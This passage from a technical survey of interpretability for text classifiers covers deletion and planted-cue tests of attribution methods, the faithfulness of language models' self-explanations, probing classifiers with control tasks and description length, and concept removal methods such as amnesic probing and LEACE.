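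They suggest training the classifier on incomplete texts too. For every training text, they added a copy with between 50% and 95% of its tokens hidden. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts. It also changed the measures a lot. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of the best explanations found by random search fell from 56 to 32 points. But this training produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

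Choosing a less disruptive replacement for the deleted words may not solve the problem either. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that, for image classifiers, replacements that keep the input closer to normal also remove less information.

Deletion scores depend on the model as well as the explanation method. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a BERT-like legal classifier with an extra penalty based on arbitrary word pairs. Its classification performance didn't change, but SHAP's sufficiency became worse. A method's worse score on one model than another therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it suits that model less well.

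Hase and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods are needed to do well on these measures. They tried random sets of words and kept whichever scored best. With the same amount of computing, this beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Searching directly is enough if we only want an explanation with low sufficiency, but it can also find odd sets of words that happen to make the model confident. On some datasets, the best-scoring sets made the model more confident than the full text did.

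### Planting a cue

Bastings and colleagues avoided deletion by building classifiers for which they knew the right answer. They took real datasets and added 20% more examples, made by inserting invented tokens into real texts and letting those tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of cue:

- Single token: one token determines the label.
- Token in context: the token determines the label only if another special token is also in the text.
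- Ordered pair: two tokens appear together, and the label depends on which comes first.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the cues. On test texts where only the cue determined the label, these classifiers got at least 99.7% right, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. The table shows what share of the top-ranked tokens were planted, for film-review sentences from SST-2. Only the top token was counted for the single-token cue, and the top two for the others.

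| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient norm finds almost all of the planted tokens for BERT, but only about half for the LSTM when the cue has two tokens. Gradient times input does much better on the LSTM than on BERT. For the LSTM, integrated gradients works best when the cue is a token in context, and gradient times input works best when it is an ordered pair. A method that passes the single-token test may therefore fail on a cue that is only slightly more complex.

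Small technical choices also affect the scores. The integrated gradients in the table use a placeholder token as the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, their score on BERT's single-token cue drops from 0.71 to 0.29. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length lowers the score on the same cue from 0.99 to about 0.4.

These results come from one training run per model. The planted cues are also cleaner than natural ones, which usually predict the label less reliably and compete with other evidence. The test checks only whether a method finds the right tokens, so it doesn't penalize the gradient norm for having no sign.

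A deletion test ranks the methods differently. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) removed tokens from film reviews in order of importance until BERT's prediction changed. This took 10% of the tokens with SHAP's scores, 46% with the gradient norm and 58% in random order. The gradient norm may do poorly because it also gives high scores to words that count against the predicted label, and deleting those strengthens the prediction. That can't be the whole explanation, because gradient times input gives signed scores and mostly did worse than the gradient norm.

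### Same data, different explanations

Zafar and colleagues mainly asked whether two classifiers trained in the same way get the same explanations. They used four pretrained encoders and four datasets, and for each combination they trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of the encoder. They also made an "untrained" classifier by putting new random top layers on the first classifier's encoder. They then compared the top 25% of tokens for texts on which both classifiers predicted the same label. The table gives the average overlap, which is the number of tokens on both lists as a percentage of the number on either list.

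| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and "untrained" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

In a text of 100 tokens, an overlap of 56% means that two lists of 25 tokens share about 18, while random lists would share about 6. Even with this much overlap, two people could enter the same text into equally accurate classifiers, get the same label and see noticeably different words highlighted.

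The result doesn't show that the highlights are unfaithful. Zafar and colleagues call the two classifiers functionally equivalent because they agreed on most test texts, but classifiers can agree on labels and still work differently, as McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs did. In fact, gradients and integrated gradients are always identical for two networks with the same output for every possible input, including blends of word vectors that no real text produces. The differences in those scores therefore show that the networks themselves differ somewhere. (SHAP's scores can also differ because of random sampling.)

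The comparison with the "untrained" classifier is also weaker evidence against attribution methods than it seems. That classifier kept the trained one's encoder, so some overlap is to be expected. Even with random top layers, a network's output depends on some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words. It is therefore unsurprising that attribution scores beat random ones in deletion tests even on this classifier, though Zafar and colleagues found this worrying. The result does show that a good deletion score is not evidence that a classifier has learned anything sensible.

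### Language models that explain themselves

A prompted language model can explain its classification in a sentence or two instead of scoring words. These self-explanations are easy to read, but the model generates them after choosing the label, and they may have little to do with how it chose.

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's explanations of its own predictions against its internal representations. Another language model first identifies which concepts from a fixed set the explanation mentions. For each concept, the researchers take the average internal vector for texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't. They then remove increasing amounts of this difference from the model's vectors while it classifies the text, and measure how the probability of its chosen label changes. A concept scores zero if its effect isn't statistically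 significant. The explanation's faithfulness is the share of its concepts that score above zero.

The table gives the average faithfulness, in percent, on AG News and on Ledgar, a set of legal texts.

| Model | AG News, label right | AG News, label wrong | Ledgar, label right | Ledgar, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 54.6 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 40.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 96.0 | 92.3 | 56.0 | 58.3 |
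| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 74.0 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 31.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 86.6 | 84.1 | 94.8 | 84.4 |

Larger models weren't consistently more faithful, and the same model could do well on one dataset and badly on the other. The scores cover only the concepts an explanation mentions, so a model could rely on a dataset cue, leave it out of its explanation, and still score 100% as long as the concepts it did mention had some effect.

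Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, test for such omissions. They insert a word into a text, or a hint such as a teacher's opinion of the answer, and see whether the model's answer changes. A faithful explanation should mention the insertion if it changed the answer and not otherwise. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, on data where half of the insertions change the answer. For two 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation was near zero.

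Rewarding the models for faithful explanations raised the correlation to between 0.40 and 0.66. If a model mentions half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.66 means its explanation is right about the insertion in 83% of cases. But models trained on one type of insertion learned little or nothing about the other. Also, the researchers determined before training which insertions mattered and didn't update this as the models changed, so part of the improvement may come from changes in the models' answers.

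*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Other models predicted a model's behaviour better when given its self-explanations, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The explanations must therefore contain information about how the model decides, though they could still leave out an important cue.

Self-explanations are also hard to test because asking for an explanation may affect the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that doing so can make a model less accurate, and argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations.

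A self-explanation may also be least reliable when the label is wrong, which is when a developer most needs it. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. Claude 4.6's explanations were much more faithful when its answer was right, scoring about 0.47 higher. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut this gap to 0.09. The gap was almost zero for ChatGPT-5's and Llama 3.1's explanations, and for separate attribution methods applied to any of the three models.

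## What does it show when a probe succeeds?

Word scores and self-explanations concern single predictions. To find out what information a network's vectors contain in general, researchers train probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's vector for a word or sentence and predicts some property, such as whether the word is a noun. If a probe does better than guessing on new examples, the vectors contain information about that property. Researchers disagree about how much more we can conclude.

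Most probes are linear. For a property with two values, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the network's vector, w and b are learned weights, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns any number into a probability. If h is (0.5, −2), w is (2, −1) and b is −1, the sum is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 and the probability is 0.88. With more than two values, the probe computes one such sum for each value and converts the sums into probabilities with softmax.

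### One study from start to finish

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models represent grammaticality separately from likelihood. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this kind of mistake, so a model trained to predict text may assign the sentence a fairly high probability.

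They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a damaged copy of each, by inserting or deleting one to five tokens or shuffling five neighbouring ones. The originals counted as grammatical and the copies as ungrammatical. (When a language model checked 5,000 pairs, it judged about 94% of the copies ungrammatical.)

Wang and colleagues then ran the sentences through six language models, whose weights they froze so that training the probe couldn't change them. These models process text from left to right, so only the vector at the last token can reflect the whole sentence. The team trained a linear probe on that vector at each layer and used held-out pairs to pick the best layer, which was usually near the middle.

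The baseline was the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of a sentence. The probe beat this baseline on three English benchmarks of grammaticality, including CoLA, although none of the errors in those benchmarks came from random damage. It also worked in languages it hadn't been trained on. With the largest Gemma 2 model tested, the probe scored a random grammatical Swedish sentence higher than a random ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the baseline. In Chinese, the figures were 67% and 58%.

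Without the baseline, we couldn't rule out that the probe just measures how likely a sentence is. The probe also did worse than the baseline at telling apart two grammatical sentences when one described a less plausible event, which is further evidence against that explanation.

### Early results on BERT's layers

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes to find where in BERT different kinds of linguistic information appear. They froze the 24-layer version without fine-tuning it, so their results describe the encoder that a text classifier starts from.

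For each of eight properties, they trained a series of probes. The probe for layer 0 received word-piece vectors that don't depend on context, and each later probe received a learned mixture that included one more layer. If Δ<sub>ℓ</sub> is the improvement in F1 from adding layer ℓ, the average layer at which BERT resolves the property is roughly

Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> ℓ Δ<sub>ℓ</sub> / Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> Δ<sub>ℓ</sub>

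If three layers add 6, 3 and 1 points, for example, the average is (6 + 6 + 3) / 10 = 1.5.

Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran separate programs for these tasks in much the same order. Information about syntax was mostly concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was more spread out.

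Individual sentences often departed from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Once the probes identified it as the thing being "smoked", they relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team.

The order in which tasks appear across BERT's layers may partly reflect how many easy examples each task has. Tenney and colleagues found that for many tasks, most examples could be solved within the first seven layers, which they attributed to shortcuts. A task with many such examples gets a low average layer even if BERT resolves the hard ones late. This seems to have happened with names of people, places and organisations, where the average layer was low but scores kept improving up to the highest layers.

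### Did the probe learn the property itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success may have little to do with what the network has learned. If a network's vectors only identified each word, a probe could still memorise that "cat" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, and it would get most parts of speech right.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. They probed ELMo, a pretrained recurrent network, using newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags in pretraining, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

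| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags but far better at memorising random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't help here, and selectivity fell slightly to 4.1.

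The most selective probe can also miss information. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a bilinear probe (the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words) scored 89.0%, while an MLP with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. The next table gives the linear probe's results on part-of-speech tagging, including those for a recurrent layer with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors.

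| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recurrent layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's first layer are more accurate than probes on its second, which barely beat probes on random weights, but the second layer has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, and that probes use the word's identity to predict the tag.

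But the second layer is more selective only because it scores lower on random tags, since it also does slightly worse on the real ones. A layer could therefore gain selectivity just by making words harder to identify, without representing parts of speech any better. The reversal also doesn't hold for grammatical dependencies, where the bilinear probe was both more accurate and slightly more selective on the first layer.

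Wang and colleagues didn't report a control task, but memorisation probably doesn't explain their results, because memorised English words would be little help with Chinese sentences. Testing a probe on data very different from its training data is another way to check for memorisation.

### Measuring the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob both have the network's vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

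In the "online" version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. She and the receiver then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next one. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far before each new block.

Suppose there are 40 binary labels, in blocks of 10, 10 and 20. Encoding the first block takes 10 bits. With representation A, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after ten examples, so each later label takes 0.15 bits and the total is 14.6 bits. With representation B, the probe reaches only 0.6 after ten examples and 0.9 after twenty, so the total is 20.4 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the property is easier to learn from A.

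Another version directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Weights that need high precision take more bits, so training removes units that take more bits to encode than they save. Voita and Titov found that the two versions gave similar results. The table below shows their results for ELMo with an MLP probe, with code lengths from the online version in thousands of bits.

| Representation | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
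|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

With the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take 75% more bits to encode. The same contrast appears when we count the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. On ELMo's first layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

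Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Either of ELMo's two layers could have the higher accuracy, depending on the random seed, but the first layer always had the shorter code. This agrees with Hewitt and Liang's accuracy ranking and contradicts their selectivity ranking. The change of unit from accuracy to bits alone doesn't explain the contradiction, because the second layer wins again, by 602 to 419, if we subtract the code length for real tags from that for random tags, as selectivity does with accuracy. The rankings differ because code length for real tags measures how easy those tags are to extract, while a layer's selectivity also increases when random tags are harder to learn from it.

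### Is the most accurate probe the best one?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that restricting probes is a mistake. If the goal is to find out how much information a representation R contains about a property T, the quantity to estimate is their mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before we see the representation, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. A probe's average loss on new data, in bits, can't be lower than H(T | R) except by chance. A better probe therefore estimates H(T | R) more closely, so using a weak one makes the representation look less informative than it is.

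But this also makes the answer predictable. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they can't contain more information about syntax than the sentence does. They can't contain less either, as long as different sentences get different vectors, because we could then in principle recover the sentence from them. By this definition, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text. The same is true of most networks with random weights, so we would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

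Pimentel and colleagues used probes to compare multilingual BERT with fastText, whose vector for a word is the same in every sentence. They tested eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. BERT's vectors gave more information about parts of speech than fastText's in only five languages. In Turkish, they appeared to give 0.13 bits less. This is impossible in theory, because BERT's vector determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector, so even the best probe had failed to extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

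For types of grammatical dependency, BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty, which the paper presents as a small gain. The gain looks larger as a share of the uncertainty that fastText left. In English, fastText left 1.00 bits and BERT left 0.45, so context removed more than half of what remained.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's concern. They wrote the probe's average loss as

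loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL is the probe's own error, the distance between its probabilities and the true ones. A low loss can therefore mean that the representation is informative or that the probe fits well. This doesn't refute the case for accurate probes, since a better probe reduces KL. It does show that when one layer gets a lower loss than another, the reason may be that the probe fits it better.

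They also argued that control tasks are equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with simpler vectors. The evidence for this is weak, because the two criteria had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings. Their proof also assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. But Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which can be identified from the representation, and no probe could otherwise have scored 92.8% on them.

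A better reply is that most researchers want to know how easy a property is to extract, not the total amount of information about it. Ease matters because a classifier's last layer can do only simple computations. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a rigorous definition of ease. One candidate is Xu and colleagues' usable information, if the chosen family of models is a family of probes.

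Simplicity can't be the only criterion either. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found that with very simple probes, random vectors and vectors that only identify the word almost always appear to encode more linguistic structure than BERT's. In tasks like part-of-speech tagging, the word itself is the best clue, and a very simple probe can't use much else. They also point out that code length, when it includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, depends on which weights the researcher assumes in advance to be likely.

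Their solution is to report the whole trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. They train many probes and keep those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. If three probes have accuracies of 90%, 88% and 95% and complexities of 2, 5 and 10, the second drops out because the first is both simpler and more accurate. They also recommend harder tasks. Probes that had to predict the full grammatical structure of a sentence did far better with BERT and similar encoders than with word vectors that don't depend on context.

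### When control tasks mislead

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where a control task and a network with random weights lead to opposite conclusions about the same probe. They put a sequence of trainable vectors in front of the text and had a frozen GPT-2 predict a symbol for the label, instead of training a classifier on top of the model. They compared this method with a linear probe and an MLP on part-of-speech tagging.

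| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But when GPT-2 has random weights, prompting does barely better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), while the other probes do much better.

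Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the random network. Prompting's accuracy on random tags fell from 74.5% to 7.7%, and the other probes' accuracy also dropped. A score on random tags therefore depends on both the representation and the probe's capacity to memorise. Pretraining may make words easier to tell apart, even though it doesn't teach GPT-2 the random tags.

The random network isn't a perfect test either. Prompting works through GPT-2's own layers, so random weights may prevent the trainable vectors from having any useful effect, as Li and colleagues mention. If so, the 13.1% doesn't show how much prompting learns by itself when the network works normally.

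### Which probes are justified?

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tried to derive the right kind of probe from mathematical principles. They proved that, under mild conditions, if two models always produce the same output scores from final vectors with the same number of dimensions, those vectors differ only by an invertible linear transformation, plus a constant shift if the output layer has a bias. A probe's success shouldn't depend on which of these equivalent forms a model uses. So for every probe in a family, the family should also contain a probe that gives the same answers on the transformed vectors.

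They also required the family to be simple, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. Only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements, and linear probes are the case of degree 1.

A probe of degree 2, or quadratic probe, can also use products of a vector's components. Suppose a vector encodes two features, a and b, each either −1 or +1, and the probe must detect whether they are equal. The product ab is +1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ, but no weighted sum of a and b separates the two cases. In such a test, a linear probe scored 50% and a quadratic probe scored 100%. Agreement between a subject and its verb has the same form, because both must be singular or both plural. For a language model with 410 million parameters, a linear combination of simple probes' scores ranked an agreeing pair above a non-agreeing one 75.5%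 of the time. A restricted quadratic combination did so 95.5% of the time, and an unrestricted one, which overfitted, did so 87.2% of the time.

The theorem is a good argument for linear probes but a weaker one against MLPs. Like linear probes, MLPs with a fixed number of hidden units can compute the same functions after a change of coordinates. They fail only the simplicity requirement, because adding two of them can produce a network that needs more units. The restricted quadratic probes that did best in the experiment fail this requirement for a similar reason. The exact result also covers only a model's final layer, while researchers often probe the middle ones.

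Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer an explanation of why linear probes work. They suggest that a network represents a sentence as a sum of bindings, each combining a vector for a word with a vector for its role. In "The actor will see the chef", "actor" is bound to the subject role, "see" to the verb role and "chef" to the object role. They fitted a formula of this kind to the vectors of six language and embedding models. Linear probes calculated from the fitted formula were mostly about as accurate as trained ones. If the formula is right, probes for subjects and objects use the same word vectors and differ only in the role they pick out. But all the sentences had the same simple structure, so we don't know how well the formula describes ordinary text.

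They also found a clear case in which linear probes miss information. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols, and all of them learned to do it perfectly. The vector that each network's input half passed to its output half must therefore have contained every symbol and its position. Yet in some of the gated networks, linear probes on that vector often misidentified the symbols at certain positions.

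## Does the classifier use what a probe finds?

A probe can read a property from a classifier's vectors even if that property has no effect on the classifier's label. Suppose an encoder turns each film review into two numbers, one for how much praise the review contains and one for whether the film is a comedy. If the output layer gives the second number a weight of zero, genre never affects the label, but a probe will still be able to identify the comedies.

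In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that trained networks encode information that doesn't help with their task. They took the inference dataset MNLI and kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help distinguish the labels. They trained some sentence encoders on these 69,652 pairs and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They did the same with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and with pairs whose objects were all singular. The table gives the accuracy of probes on a recurrent encoder, where guessing would score 50%.

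| Property | Encoder trained on ordinary pairs | Encoder trained on pairs without variation in the property |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes can't have done this by memorising words, because the verbs and nouns that determined the answers in their test data didn't appear in their training data. Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors, but less of the information about number did. When the encoder started from random word vectors, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% on tense, from 76.5% to 67.7% on subject number, and from 72.3% to 63.9% on object number. Even with random vectors, it hardly mattered whether the training pairs varied in tense (63.8% against 63.1%).

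In these results, a probe's accuracy is the same for a network that had no reason to use tense, so we can't use that accuracy to determine whether an ordinary MNLI classifier uses tense or ignores it.

Ravichander and colleagues also made an artificial task with strings of the letters "a" and "b". One string "entails" another if both start with the same letter. They then inserted a "c" further along, following one of four rules:

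- in a random half of the strings
- in premises that start with "a"
- in all strings that start with "a"
- in both strings whenever the label is entailment

Probes could detect the "c" well above chance in all four versions, including the one where it was pure noise. Across networks with state vectors of 10 to 600 numbers, accuracy on the task stayed the same, but the probes did worse on the smaller networks. Irrelevant information therefore seems to survive partly because a large network has room for it.

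### Removing a property

A more direct test is to remove the property from the vectors and see whether the network's output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probes do no better than always guessing the most common value.
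4. Pass the altered vectors through the rest of the network and measure how much its output changes.
5. Do the same after removing equally many random directions, because almost any damage to the vectors can lower accuracy.

Removing a direction w from a vector h gives

h′ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

Suppose a comedy review has the vector (1, 3), where the first number is praise and the second is genre. If the probe's weights are w = (0, 1), then h · w is 3, w · w is 1, and h′ is (1, 0). A classifier that calls a review positive whenever the first number is above zero still calls this one positive, so we correctly conclude that it doesn't use genre here. If a classifier instead requires the two numbers to add up to more than 2, the total falls from 4 to 1 and the label changes.

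Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the final vectors of BERT-base, before any fine-tuning. The task was to predict the word at each position, with that word visible in the input. BERT got 94% right before the removal.

| Property | Most common value (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
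| Type of grammatical dependency | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes find phrase boundaries far more often than chance, but removing those boundaries does not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them only in earlier layers. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was below 0.1 in absolute value, but six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation. The phrase boundaries are therefore better evidence that a property can be unimportant even when a probe can find it.

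The result for dependencies means little, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors ruins word prediction even if the directions are random. The researchers also gave the network the correct values of each removed property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92% for every property except dependencies, where it reached only 74%, so removing dependencies had probably removed other information as well.

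The damage also varied between types of word. In a version where BERT had to predict hidden words from their context, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags cut accuracy on nouns from 43% to 34% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. In one case, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

Removing a property can also change our understanding of what each layer does. Tenney and colleagues found that parts of speech are readable early in BERT. But when Elazar and colleagues removed them from one layer at a time, with the words visible, word prediction worsened most at layer 11 of 12. A probe on an early layer therefore doesn't tell us where the network relies on the information. These removal experiments measured word prediction, and a sentiment classifier made from BERT may use other properties, so the test has to be repeated on that classifier.

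### Removing too much and too little

The method assumes that a probe's direction encodes only the property the probe was trained to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed why this is often false.

Suppose comedies get better reviews than other films in our data. A probe for comedies may then give some weight to praise and learn w = (1, 2) instead of (0, 1). For the comedy review (1, 3), h · w is 7 and w · w is 5, so removal gives (−0.4, 0.2). The classifier, which uses only praise, now labels the review negative. A review of another film with the same amount of praise, (1, −3), becomes (2, −1) and stays positive. The labels now depend on genre, but only because the removal mixed the two numbers. We would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using genre all along.

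A probe for genre can also use praise, even when genre alone would let it get every answer right. Kumar and colleagues proved this for linear probes that keep the boundary as far as possible from the training examples. If praise also predicts genre for the examples nearest the boundary, using both features moves the boundary farther from those examples, so the probe uses both.

They then tested classifiers that had no reason to use the property. For MNLI, the task was to recognise contradictions, and the property was whether the hypothesis contained a negation such as "no" or "never". They fine-tuned RoBERTa on examples that all had the same value of this property, then removed negation using data in which it was correlated with contradiction. Accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every level of correlation they tried. On two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60%. Comparing with random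 directions probably wouldn't expose the error, because a probe that has picked up task features will remove them much faster than random directions do.

Removal can also be incomplete. Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from single layers of BERT, again with the words visible, and then trained new probes on the layers above. After removal from any of the first seven layers, these probes came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. Later layers had evidently rebuilt the property from traces that a linear probe couldn't detect. So the network may still be using a property even if removing it does little damage.

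### What least-squares erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a more careful method, least-squares concept erasure, which doesn't train any probes. It relies on the fact that the average of a linear score over a group of texts is the score of the group's average vector. So if texts with and without a property have the same average vector, every linear score has the same average in both groups. The paper proves that the best linear predictor of the property then does no better than a constant guess, under any of the usual (convex) loss functions. It also proves the converse, that if no linear predictor beats a constant guess, the two average vectors must be equal.

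LEACE (the method takes its name from the paper) changes the vectors so that these averages coincide. Among all linear edits that achieve this, it makes the smallest change in mean squared distance. For a property with two values, it moves each vector along the line that connects the two averages:

r(x) = x − δ [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the two group averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the components of the vectors vary together. This form assumes that Σ has an inverse. LEACE removes 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. The older procedure removed 360, and even then probes could do better than guessing the most common tag.

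Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' tests. With the older procedure, random directions now did more damage than the chosen ones for dependencies and for the 45 part-of-speech tags, which leaves no evidence that BERT uses either. LEACE gave a clearer answer:

| Property | Words right after older procedure (%) | Words right after LEACE (%) | Random removal, same size as LEACE (%) |
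|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical dependency | 8.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

BERT seems to use all three properties to predict words, but far less than the first results suggested. The loss for dependencies is about 7 points instead of 87.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose one number is left after erasure. In texts with the property, it is −2 or 2 equally often, and in texts without the property, it is always 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way gives every text the same probability. A network that squares the number can tell the two groups apart perfectly. A transformer's layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to do something similar. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the averages.

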